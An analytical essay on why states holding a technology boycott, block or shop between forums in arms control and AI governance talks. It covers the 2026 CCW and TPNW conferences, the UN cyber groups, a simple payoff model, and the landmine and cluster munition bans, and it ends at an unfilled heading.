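# Boycotts, absences and forum shopping in international technology governance

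## What counts as a boycott, an absence or forum shopping?

Governments write international rules for powerful technologies at treaty conferences, in standing United Nations bodies and at summits of a few days called by a host country. None of these can compel anyone to attend or agree. The states and companies that hold the technology often have the most to lose from rules on it. Many of them stay away, attend to stop a decision, or put their effort into another forum where they expect a better result. This has long happened in arms control, with landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and it is now happening in talks on artificial intelligence (AI).

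Two arms control meetings in late 2026 ended very differently. In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, ended a review conference on 21 November after a long argument over autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The main military powers all attended. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from powers including the United States and Russia kept the 128 parties from opening treaty negotiations. The delegates agreed instead to spend two years drafting an instrument and to decide its legal force afterwards. The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), in force since 2021, held their first review conference in New York from 30 November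 to 4 December. No nuclear-armed state belongs to that treaty. Its members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

The Geneva talks included the states that held the weapons but settled on no rule, while the New York talks produced a total ban without any of those states. Which result is worth more depends on what a forum is expected to achieve, and comparing them requires clearly defined terms.

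A technology holder is a state or company that possesses, builds or controls the technology the rules would cover. Absence is any full or partial lack of participation, whether it is declared, unexplained or due to not being invited. A boycott is a type of absence, a declared refusal to attend that is meant to deny standing to the forum. Forum shopping is choosing the forum most likely to produce the outcome one wants.

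A boycott differs from an absence in its intent, which is hard to establish because governments do not always give reasons and the reasons they give may not be the real ones. Japan's conduct in November 2026 is a fairly clear case. *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Toshimitsu Motegi said Japan would not go to the TPNW conference even as an observer, because "attending the conference would send the wrong message." A government that stays away because its presence would lend support is boycotting. If Japan had sent nobody and given no reason, "absence" would be the safer word. Japan is an unusual boycotter in one respect, since it has no nuclear weapons and relies on American ones for its protection. According to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*, Motegi also called the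 involvement of nuclear-armed countries essential to a world without such weapons, a view that suggests how one state's absence can give another an excuse to stay away.

Both strong and weaker states engage in forum shopping. In Geneva, Russia cited its own earlier paper, which argued that talks on autonomous weapons must balance humanitarian concerns with defence interests inside the CCW's consensus framework. Russia was choosing the venue where it has a veto. In 1996, by contrast, Canada was dissatisfied with what consensus in the CCW had produced on landmines, and it invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside the convention, where no military power could block it.

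### Degrees of refusal

Full participation means sending people with authority to negotiate and then accepting the outcome. Holders fall short of this in seven ways, which can be ordered from mildest to most emphatic.

The mildest form of absence is hardly a refusal, because the organisers *never invited* the state that holds the technology. In 2023 the G7, a club of seven rich democracies, wrote a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. China is not a member and had no seat. A stronger signal is a *low-level delegation*, whose members listen and report home but cannot commit their government. China, which then held one of the world's largest stocks of landmines, sent only an observer to the Ottawa conference of December 1997, where other governments signed the ban. Next is *attending without signing*. At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance gave a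 speech for the United States, but the United States and Britain both declined to sign the closing declaration.

*Attending and blocking* needs a rule that lets one participant stop the rest. American and Russian conduct in Geneva is the obvious recent example. Most blocking happens during drafting, and seldom as a dramatic "no" in the final session. In late October, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026), a Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee had proposed treaty negotiations, with a "draft protocol" by 2028. The mandate that survived kept the two-year period but dropped the commitment to a treaty.

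Where there is no veto, the holder can only put its opposition on record by *voting against*. Russia did so in December 2023, when the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 votes in favour and four against. The *declared boycott*, as in Japan's case, goes further because the government refuses to take part in the meeting as well as to accept its outcome. *Withdrawal* comes last because the state takes back consent it had given. North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the 1968 treaty meant to limit their spread, and it tested a nuclear device in 2006.

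This order ranks how openly a government rejects a forum, not how much it harms the text. A delegation that attends and blocks may do far more to a draft than a boycotter, which cannot object. For example, members of the TPNW and the NPT, two nuclear treaties, both seek consensus at their review conferences. The TPNW's members reached it at their first attempt, on a declaration that condemns "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). No nuclear-armed government would have accepted that phrase. The NPT's parties include the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and its 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a consensus outcome, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied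 by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure to disputes. A state that boycotts a consensus body gives up its veto there, presumably because it thinks the body's decisions will not affect it.

### Four kinds of forum

What a refusal achieves therefore depends on how the forum decides and on what its decisions bind anyone to do.

| Forum | How it decides | What one holder's refusal does | Legal force |
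|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty conference, such as the 2017 talks on the nuclear ban | Delegates look for agreement but can adopt the text by vote, usually with a two-thirds majority | Leaves the text standing; the holder simply does not join | Binds the states that ratify, and no others |
| Consensus convention, such as the CCW | A decision passes only if no party formally objects | Stops the decision | A protocol binds the parties that accept it; a political text binds nobody |
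| General Assembly vote | Simple majority for most matters, with one vote per state | Adds one vote to the "no" column | A recommendation |
| Summit declaration, such as those of the AI summits | No vote; the host circulates a text and each government decides whether to endorse it | Leaves a gap in the list of names | None; a political promise |

The first row leaves out the step between signing a treaty and ratifying it. A government that signs a treaty promises not to undermine its purpose, but the treaty's obligations bind it only once it ratifies. The TPNW has 75 parties and 26 further signatories. The General Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, told the New York conference that this total was a majority of the world's countries. That is correct only if one counts the governments that have not yet ratified, since the 75 bound by the ban are well short of half.

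The same level of support can have different effects in different forums. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument on autonomous weapons or were open to negotiating one. That would normally be enough to win a vote in the General Assembly, but it was not enough to secure a negotiating mandate in Geneva. Three weeks before the Geneva conference opened, 163 countries had voted for a resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad political support for international controls on such weapons, but the resolution is not legally binding.

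An Assembly majority can still affect the law indirectly, by calling a treaty conference. The Assembly voted in December 2016 to open negotiations on a nuclear ban, and the conference adopted the treaty the following July. A power with a veto in Geneva therefore has reason to watch the votes in New York and to insist that the subject belongs in Geneva.

These categories fit companies poorly. A firm that builds the most capable AI models has no vote in a treaty conference, the CCW or the General Assembly, and it can be "absent" from them only in the sense that nobody gave it a seat. Summit hosts do invite companies and ask them for pledges, so a company's refusal there is meaningful.

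### Two yardsticks: legitimacy and results

Legitimacy has a normative sense, the right to make rules, and a sociological sense, others' belief that a body has that right. Scharpf's *Reflections on Multilevel Legitimacy* (2007) draws a similar distinction between normative and empirical legitimacy, and adds a functional kind. The belief can be measured where pollsters ask about it. Scharpf's *No Exit from the Euro Rescuing Trap* (2014) reports that average trust in the European Union fell from 57 to 33 percent between September 2007 and the end of 2012. No comparable series exists for the CCW or an AI summit, so evidence of belief has to come from conduct: who ratifies, who votes, who sends a minister, and who explains a refusal.

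For the normative sense, the most useful distinction also comes from Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist who wrote mainly about the European Union. He separated input legitimacy, which concerns how participatory the rule-making process is, from output legitimacy, which concerns how well the rule solves the problem. The usual shorthand, borrowed from Abraham Lincoln, is government by the people and government for the people.

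Input legitimacy is hard to judge when the people affected disagree. Scharpf (1998) sees two possible answers within a purely input-oriented view: to govern by the widest possible agreement or to follow the majority. The CCW takes the first approach and the General Assembly the second. States can therefore claim input legitimacy both for a resolution passed over the objections of the main military powers and for a consensus text that those powers have weakened, but on incompatible grounds.

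Vivien Schmidt, another scholar of the European Union, added throughput legitimacy to input and output legitimacy in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2010). It covers what happens in the "black box" between the demands that go in and the decisions that come out. Her criteria are whether the process is efficient, accountable, transparent and open to influence by organised groups. In the journal version she also listed inclusiveness. Most complaints about closed-door consultations or last-minute drafts are throughput complaints. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, concluded that throughput is indispensable but no substitute for input or output. By that reasoning, even scrupulously fair talks cannot make up for a membership that excludes most of those concerned, or for a rule that changes nothing.

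Scharpf developed the scheme for the European Union, which has citizens and elections, so it needs some care when applied to the forums compared here, whose members are mostly governments. He emphasized output because he thought Europe lacked the collective identity that popular input requires. The world as a whole lacks it too. If his reasoning carries over, the most important question is whether a forum's rules solve the problem, and missing holders do the most damage to a forum's ability to do that.

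One reply is that governments are not the only people affected. Asagiri (2026), in *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review*, points out that atomic bomb survivors and opposition lawmakers travelled to New York while the Japanese government's seat stayed empty. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima at thirteen, addressed the opening. Hiroshima's mayor called the government's stance "clearly contrary to the wishes" of the survivors. Some of the Japanese people with the strongest claim to a voice at the conference therefore had one, even though their government did not. It is not clear whether their part counts as input or throughput, and Schmidt concedes that the border is fuzzy when such groups take a direct part in the process.

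The other measure, results, has four parts. The easiest to check is whether a forum adopted a text. Another is coverage, the share of the technology held by those who accept the rules, counted in warheads for nuclear weapons, stockpiled mines for landmines and leading models for AI. The unit matters because the TPNW covers 75 states but none of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads that exist.

A rule's depth is how much it requires those who accept it to change what they would otherwise do. A rule can be strict on paper without being deep. The TPNW forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, but a country with no such weapons and no nuclear-armed protector gives up very little by joining. The same treaty would be deep for Japan, which would have to renounce the American nuclear guarantee that Motegi calls necessary to the country's peace. An agreement's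 depth therefore depends on who has joined it, and judging a strict treaty by its text alone can overstate what it achieved.

The other three are meant to change behaviour, and that change is by far the hardest to establish. Rahman told the New York conference that the global nuclear stockpile is expected to grow. This is discouraging for the treaty's supporters, but it does not show what effect the ban has had, since nobody knows how fast the stockpile would be growing without it. The ban may also affect states that have not joined. Diplomats and campaigners speak of stigma, the damage to a state's reputation from having or using a technology that many states have condemned. A government that never signs may still stop exporting a weapon because its allies or its banks object. Finding that out takes years of records on production, transfer and use from before and after the ban.

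## Why would a state stay away from talks on a technology it holds?

A government that stays away from a negotiation cannot amend the draft, trade concessions or object, yet states with a great deal at stake often stay away. Scholars have several explanations, but most come from work on trade, money or patents and need some adjusting to apply to weapons.

### Leaving, complaining and going it alone

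The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic terms in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People dissatisfied with an organisation can leave it (exit) or complain and try to change it (voice), and loyalty makes them try voice before exit. One of Hirschman's cases was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railway lost those who would have complained loudest.

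Exit can also strengthen a state's voice. Morse and Keohane (2014) point out in *Contested multilateralism* that the legal scholar Laurence Helfer applied this idea to treaties, where a state may get more of a hearing if it withdraws or threatens to. The threat works only if the other states would lose something by its departure. They usually would if it holds the technology, because rules on a weapon achieve much less without the states that have most of it.

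Gruber (2000), in *Ruling the World*, asks why states join arrangements that leave them worse off than before. The answer is "go-it-alone power", which the founders of an arrangement hold when they would benefit from it even if others refused to join. Suppose two countries sign a trade pact that a third country did not want. The third country can no longer choose the world without the pact. It can only join, or stay outside while investment moves to its neighbours, so it joins voluntarily but is still worse off than before the pact. Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Gruber (2004), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, counts among the influential states those that can remove the status quo from everyone else's options. The political scientist Richard Rosecrance, reviewing *Ruling the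 World* in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised its insight into why states join but disputed its explanation for the growing number and strength of institutions.

The power to act without others mostly favours a state that already holds a weapon, because it needs nobody's agreement to keep it. States without the weapon can also agree a ban among themselves, as governments did with landmines. But staying outside a ban may harm only the holder's reputation, whereas a country that stays outside a trade pact loses trade. Whether the holder eventually joins the ban therefore depends on how much it minds the stigma.

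### Choosing where to talk

Members of regional trade agreements can often choose where to bring a dispute. A NAFTA country with a complaint against another could file it under NAFTA, take it to the World Trade Organization (WTO), or drop it. Busch (2007), in *Overlapping Institutions, Forum Shopping, and Dispute Settlement in International Trade*, argues that this choice depends on the precedent a ruling would set as well as the chance of winning. Some complainants want a precedent they can use against all their trading partners, some want one that affects only a few, and others want none at all. That would explain why NAFTA members often took disputes with each other to the WTO. If the reasoning carries over to arms control, a government might avoid a conference even if it could accept the draft, because a success there would make the next conference easier to call.

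States also move rule-making from one international body to another, which Helfer calls regime shifting. Patents are the standard example, and Morse and Keohane describe the first shift. By the early 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection in developing countries. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) was the natural forum, but each member has one vote there, and developing countries were demanding lower standards for themselves. The United States and other rich countries took the subject to the world trade talks instead, where they could make access to the new trading system depend on patent protection. The resulting 1994 agreement, known as TRIPS, sets minimum standards for every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), and members can enforce them through its dispute procedure. Developing countries and campaign groups then took the subject to bodies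 concerned with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, where they expected more sympathy.

Benvenisti and Downs (2007), in *The Empire's New Clothes*, thought the spread of overlapping institutions mainly served powerful states, though some lawyers regarded it as healthy competition. When each body deals with one narrow subject, weak states find it harder to build coalitions across subjects. Blurred boundaries between bodies make it harder for courts to reconcile their rules. Since nobody appears to have designed the system, nobody takes the blame for it. If a body becomes too responsive to weaker states, a powerful state can take the issue to another body.

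Morse and Keohane use the term "contested multilateralism" for cases in which a coalition challenges one multilateral institution by moving to another, or by creating one with conflicting rules. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions qualify, and weaker states made both over the opposition of the United States, China and Russia. But a state's power still largely determines whether it has another forum to turn to. A coalition of mostly weak states may manage only a symbolic challenge. In 1976, for instance, the UN General Assembly objected to International Monetary Fund loans to South Africa with no real prospect of stopping them, although the objection may have contributed to restrictions years later.

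They also describe when a move becomes likely. A coalition first fails to change an institution from within. If it has no alternative, nothing happens. If it has one that the other members believe it will use, the institution normally adapts and the coalition has no need to leave. A move becomes likely when the other members don't believe the threat, or when a member with a veto, which every member has under a consensus rule, blocks the change.

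The effect of forum shopping on the rules themselves seems to depend on how similar the forums are. According to Pratt (2019), who tested a formal model on development finance and election monitoring, forum shopping generally reduces how much states change their policies when the institutions are substitutes for one another. It can increase policy change when institutions with more demanding rules also offer their members greater benefits. Weapons treaties seldom offer such extra benefits, so the first result is probably more relevant to them.

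### A small model of the choice

Suppose, using numbers chosen only for illustration, that a state holding a technology suffers a stigma of 4 if a text condemning the technology passes in its absence. In a consensus forum, the state can attend and block the text, but it then incurs blame of 1. In a majority forum, it cannot block the text. Attending lets it soften the text, which reduces the stigma by 1, but its presence also gives the text more authority, which adds 3.

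| Forum | Holder attends | Holder stays away | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | −1 | −4 | Attend and block |
| Majority, text softened by 1 | −6 (4 − 1 + 3) | −4 | Stay away |
| Majority, text softened by 5 | −2 (4 − 5 + 3) | −4 | Attend |

The same holder, with the same interests, attends the consensus forum and boycotts the majority one. The last row shows that it has no fixed aversion to majority forums, since it would attend if it could soften the text by 5. It breaks even at a softening of 3, which equals the authority its presence lends. The original stigma of 4 does not affect this choice, because the holder suffers it either way. In this model, campaigners who make a weapon more shameful therefore give its owner no more reason to attend a majority conference, but more reason to attend a consensus forum and block the text.

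The model predicts that holders will attend consensus forums and obstruct there, and will avoid majority forums unless they expect to soften the text by more than their presence strengthens it. The prediction would be wrong if holders regularly missed consensus talks at which a damaging text had a real chance of passing, or regularly attended majority conferences where they had no hope of changing the draft. Researchers have to judge a holder's expectations beforehand, from early drafts and voting records, because inferring them from its attendance would make the model impossible to refute.

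The military powers attend General Assembly votes even though they often lose. They are already UN members, so one more appearance adds almost nothing to the Assembly's legitimacy, and even a slight softening of a resolution makes attendance worthwhile. The nuclear powers stayed away from the nuclear ban treaty's review conference, which works by consensus, but attending would not have let them block anything. Only parties have a say in that consensus, and a nuclear power would have to accept the ban to become one.

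Blocking also protects the holder only if the other states cannot take the text to another forum. Suppose there is a probability *p* that, after a veto, they pass it in a majority forum. The holder's average loss from blocking is then 1 + 4*p*, or 3 when *p* is one half. At those odds, it should accept any compromise with a loss below 3. With no rival forum, it should refuse any compromise with a loss above 1. The threat to leave therefore gets the coalition a stronger text, as one would expect from Hirschman's argument.

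A holder may also misjudge *p*. Morse and Keohane give the example of the UN Security Council, which kept a list of terrorism suspects whose assets all states had to freeze and gave those listed little chance to contest it. European courts had signalled that they might object, but the Council made only minor changes until the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's version of the sanctions in 2008. The Council then appointed an ombudsperson, and in 2011 it decided that a name the ombudsperson recommended removing would come off the list unless the responsible committee agreed by consensus to keep it. Previously, the committee had needed consensus to remove a name.

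### What the model leaves out

The model treats a state as a single calculating actor, but domestic politics often prevents a state from acting like one. In 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a North Korean vessel carrying Scud-like missiles, and had to release it within two days because there was no legal ground to seize the cargo. The obvious remedy was to amend the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. However, the US Senate has never ratified the convention, which, according to Morse and Keohane, made an amendment infeasible for Washington. In 2003 the United States instead launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, an informal arrangement for intercepting such shipments, with ten partner countries. By 2012 it had more than 100 participants. This was forum shopping by a great power, but the Senate had already ruled out the ordinary route.

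*Alliance discipline* can keep away states that don't hold the technology themselves. Before the UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to open talks on a nuclear ban, the United States sent its NATO allies a paper urging them to vote against the talks and to stay out if they went ahead. An ally must then weigh the risk of displeasing its protector as well as its own reputation. The table does not include that risk, which could outweigh any hope of softening the text.

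*Secrecy* is a harder motive to document. A delegation that argues over where to draw the line between permitted and forbidden systems may reveal which side its own programmes fall on. But this seems to explain silence better than absence, because a government can send a diplomat with instructions to disclose nothing.

Finally, a government may *sincerely believe that the forum is the wrong one*. China never joined the Proliferation Security Initiative. Its foreign ministry said in 2003 that states should deal with proliferation within international legal frameworks, and the following year China insisted that the Security Council delete all references to interdiction from a resolution on proliferation. The objection has merit, since a self-selected group of states was changing practice at sea. But China also has a veto in the Security Council and had none in the initiative, so both principle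 and interest gave it reason to prefer the Council. Principle and interest conflict only when a government defends a forum in which it expects to lose, and such cases are rare.

### Two UN groups on cybersecurity

Cybersecurity is a good test of these ideas because Russia and the United States, which sponsored rival proposals, both held the technology. Russia put information security on the UN's agenda in 1998, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*. For years, small groups of governmental experts did the work, and they could report only if every member agreed. The 2016–2017 group failed to agree, and in 2018 the two countries each proposed a way forward.

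The American text continued the expert group, while the Russian one created an open-ended working group that any UN member could join. According to CADE's *UN General Assembly decides to continue GGE and establish an open-ended group*, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, approved the Russian text by 109 votes to 45 and the American text by 139 to 11. The UN has 193 members, so at least 55 governments must have voted for both, evidently seeing no need to choose.

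The sponsors disagreed about substance as well as format. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, noted that the Russian resolution allowed the new group to change norms that states had already agreed on, and that it emphasized state sovereignty more than earlier texts had. Western governments mostly thought the existing norms were sufficient and wanted states to carry them out. Russia wanted new, binding obligations, and a body open to all states gave it a larger audience for them.

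Strictly, this falls outside Morse and Keohane's concept, which covers conflict between institutions, because the General Assembly created both groups. It was still forum shopping in the ordinary sense, since each side designed a forum that suited it.

Neither side boycotted the other's group. The United States voted against the open-ended group but then took part in it, and Russia and China sat in the expert group. The model would predict this, because both bodies worked by consensus and no state that attended could be outvoted. Russia had a majority, yet it wrote into its resolution that the open-ended group would act "on a consensus basis", in the words of the United Nations press release. Voting would have given the 45 opponents a reason to stay away, though Russia may have chosen consensus simply to keep a veto of its own. This is a fairly weak test of the model, since neither group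 was likely to produce a text that carried much stigma.

Both tracks, the open-ended group and the expert group, reached agreement and adopted reports in 2021. Later that year the United States and Russia jointly sponsored a resolution that welcomed both reports. The expert format lapsed, and a second open-ended group carried on alone. It adopted its final report on 11 July 2025, after eleven week-long sessions (ICT4Peace, 2026). The report provided for a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which the Assembly established that December. At the Mechanism's first substantive session in July 2026, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, welcomed a process that was "permanent, single-track, and consensually agreed" (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*).

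*Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that a costly challenge to an institution reduces cooperation at first but can make agreement easier later, because it shows others that the challengers are serious. The rivalry between the cyber tracks, which ended in one forum, fits this sequence, but it could equally have ended because small delegations were tired of covering two sets of meetings.

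EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) observes that the original dispute, over binding obligations, has moved intact into the new single forum, where every state has a veto in practice. The Mechanism inherited only eleven voluntary norms, an understanding that international law applies in cyberspace, and measures such as a directory of emergency contacts. The expert groups had produced nothing binding even before the split, so Pratt's finding about substitute institutions does not readily explain the lack of binding rules.

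The veto now extends to who may attend. A single state could exclude any company, researcher or campaign group that applied for accreditation, without giving a reason. According to EU Cyber Direct, states blocked 50 of the 92 applicants, many of whom operate or defend the networks under discussion. The Mechanism's first chair also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of the forums the United States and China now choose between.

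## Did the landmine and cluster munition bans work without the largest military powers?

The United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. They also stayed out of the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions, which are shells, rockets and bombs that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. The bans took effect in 1999 and 2010. Members destroyed tens of millions of weapons, and most have kept to the rules. The powers that stayed out changed less, mainly where they had little to give up, and the war in Ukraine has since reversed some of those changes.

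### How landmines left the CCW

The CCW had included a protocol on mines since 1980, and its parties spent 1995 and 1996 trying to strengthen it. Governments that relied on mines had a veto, so the amended protocol of May 1996 went about as far as they would accept. Armies could still use antipersonnel mines if each contained enough metal for a detector to find it. Mines laid by hand could stay live indefinitely inside a marked, fenced and guarded field. Mines scattered from aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves within 30 days, with a failure rate of no more than one in ten. Governments could delay the most expensive requirements for nine years. The protocol extended the rules to civil wars, a real gain, but by then dozens of governments wanted a total ban.

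In October 1996 Canada hosted about 50 governments in Ottawa. At the close its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them back to sign a treaty banning landmines by the end of 1997, though nobody had yet negotiated one. Austria wrote the first draft. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of humanitarian groups, had a seat in the talks. Governments had to endorse the goal of a total ban before they could take part fully. The rules for the last round, in Oslo in September 1997, allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote.

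In January 1997 the Clinton administration proposed negotiating on landmines in the Conference on Disarmament rather than through the Ottawa process. The Conference is a standing body in Geneva that includes Russia and China and works by consensus. The proposal had some merit, since those two countries held far more mines than any country likely to sign in Ottawa. But the Conference never began negotiations on mines, and in August the United States announced that it would join the talks in Oslo.

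The American delegation asked for five changes: an exception for the Korean peninsula, a nine-year delay before the main obligations applied, stronger verification, a right to withdraw in wartime, and a definition that excluded the antipersonnel mines the United States packed with anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing them. The conference chair, Jacob Selebi of South Africa, gave the delegation an extra day to find support. The United States found too little, withdrew its proposals and did not sign.

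The other delegations had several reasons to refuse. An exception for Korea would have invited every government with a tense border to ask for its own. The change of definition would have let the richest army keep its modern mines while poorer ones destroyed their simpler types. Campaigners had also spent a year insisting on a text without exceptions, and under the two-thirds rule the conference did not need American consent. The concessions would have added little coverage. The United States had more than ten million antipersonnel mines, but Russia and China had many more and were not offering to join on any terms. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty.

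### The same route for cluster munitions

The cluster munition ban also followed a failure in the CCW. In the summer of 2006, Israel fired cluster munitions containing millions of small bombs into southern Lebanon, and many of the bombs lay unexploded in fields and villages. That November, the CCW's review conference could not agree to negotiate binding rules on cluster munitions. Norway announced it would host talks outside the CCW, and after meetings in Oslo, Lima, Vienna and Wellington, 107 governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

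The United States stayed away from the cluster munition talks and relied on its allies to raise its main concern. Several NATO members feared that their soldiers would break the law by fighting beside American units that used cluster munitions. They obtained a clause that lets treaty members take part in joint operations with non-members. The treaty also exempts a few weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, each of which must seek out a single target and disable itself if it fails. The United States got part of what it wanted without attending, which it had failed to do by attending the landmine talks in 1997, but it needed allies in the negotiations who shared the problem.

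The states that held most of the world's cluster munitions then tried to write a milder rule than the 2008 ban in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A draft protocol, ready in November 2011, would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, allowed newer ones with a single safeguard, such as a self-destruct device, and given governments up to twelve years to phase out the rest. The United States backed the draft and said it would immediately rule out about a third of the American stockpile. Some 50 governments, most of them members of the 2008 ban, objected, and the draft failed.

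Consensus rules usually protect the countries that hold a technology, but here opponents of cluster munitions used them to block a treaty weaker than the existing ban. It is hard to say whether they were right. They gave up a modest rule that might have applied to the countries with most of the weapons. But they feared the new treaty would make cluster munitions respectable again, and no humanitarian treaty had ever set a lower standard than one already in force. A country that held the weapons might have joined the weaker treaty and called itself compliant.

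### What the members did

Most of the available figures come from the two campaigns' own research arm, the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, but governments and the United Nations use them too, and no comparable count exists. The table uses the 2026 editions where they have a figure and earlier editions otherwise.

| | Landmine ban | Cluster munition ban |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | 162 | 112 |
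| Stocks destroyed by parties | Over 55 million mines | About 1.5 million munitions, holding some 179 million submunitions |
| Producers | 12 states on the 2025 list, four of them apparently active | Evidence of production in nine states |
| States with reported recent use | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea | Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar, Iran, Thailand |
| Recorded casualties in 2025 | 6,929, including other unexploded weapons | 1,063 |

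Members have a good record of destroying their stocks. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), 94 parties have finished destroying their antipersonnel mines. Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both still have stocks. Another 62 parties keep small numbers of mines for training. By the end of 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stocks of cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since governments adopted the convention in 2008.

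The casualty figures are less encouraging. The Monitor counted more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 1999, and fewer than 3,500 in 2013. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was the highest since 2020. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still credits the treaty with having "dramatically reduced casualties", which seems fair for its first fifteen years. The recent increase comes largely from countries outside the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives 1,891 casualties for Myanmar and 1,602 for Syria, together half the world total. Neither country is a party.

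Improvised mines, made mostly by armed groups that cannot join a treaty, caused 2,077 casualties in 2024, more than any other type. Casualties from factory-made antipersonnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540. The factory-made mines are more relevant to judging the ban, because they come from the state arsenals it was meant to empty.

Deaths and injuries from cluster munitions vary with the wars being fought. Scoop's *Civilian Casualties Rise, Despite Progress In Eliminating Cluster Bombs* (2021) gives 277 casualties for 2018 and 360 for 2020. According to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026), casualties in 2025 were nearly 240 percent higher than in 2024, although members and their partners cleared more contaminated land in 2025 than in any previous year.

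Much of the good these treaties did was in countries such as Cambodia, Mozambique and Angola, which were contaminated with mines made elsewhere. A ban that brings in the affected countries, obliges them to clear their land and attracts money for the work can save lives even if no major power signs. But members' clearance work has depended partly on money from the United States, which has joined neither treaty and was among the three largest donors to mine clearance in 2024. A freeze on American aid in February 2025 disrupted the clearance of cluster munitions in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, according to Human Rights Watch.

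### Did the outsiders change too?

Supporters of the bans claim that the treaties changed the conduct of states that never joined. The best evidence is the trade in mines. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines and many exported them, but the legal trade has almost stopped since the mid-1990s. China, Israel, Pakistan and the United States, all outside the mine ban treaty, declared moratoria on exports. Most of the former producers have permanently stopped making mines.

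The treaty does not account for the whole fall in the landmine trade. The American export moratorium dates from 1992, five years before the Ottawa signing, and the trade had largely collapsed by the time the ban entered into force. The campaign against mines may well have caused both the collapse and the treaty.

Stocks present a similar problem. Early editions of the Monitor put the mines held by states outside the treaty at about 160 million, while recent ones suggest fewer than 50 million, of which Russia has more than half. This drop is larger than the number of mines that members destroyed, but a large part of it comes from a better estimate of China's stock and shows very little about disarmament. Researchers had once credited China with 110 million mines, and China later put its own stock at under five million.

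American policy on mines has the clearest record, and it has changed direction repeatedly.

| Year | American decision on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| 1992 | Congress suspends exports |
| 1998 | Clinton aims to join the treaty by 2006 if the armed forces find alternatives |
| 2004 | Bush drops that aim, but gives up long-lasting mines from 2010 |
| 2014 | Obama ends production and limits use to the Korean peninsula |
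| 2020 | Trump lifts the geographical limit |
| 2022 | Biden restores the limit |
| 2024 | Biden approves two transfers of mines to Ukraine |
| 2025 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinds the 2022 policy |

Between the Gulf War of 1991 and the end of the Biden administration, American forces are known to have used antipersonnel mines only once, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, although they fought two long wars and no treaty barred them from using the mines. This record suggests restraint, but every US landmine policy in that period kept mines available for Korea, the one place where American planners thought they might need them against a large invading army.

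The United States moved towards the ban on cluster munitions and then away from it. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would stop using any type that left more than one percent of its submunitions unexploded. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions, partly because of the political climate. The Pentagon dropped the 2018 deadline in 2017. In July 2023 President Biden waived a legal limit on exports to send cluster shells to Ukraine, and further deliveries followed.

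Israel and the United States now plan to supply each other with cluster munitions. According to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026), Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions and transfer them to the United States. The report found no sign of new production in the United States but some indications that the government plans it. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress of a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) reports that Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped making them. Supporters of the ban could cite that change a few years ago, but it no longer holds.

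### Bower's argument and its strongest critics

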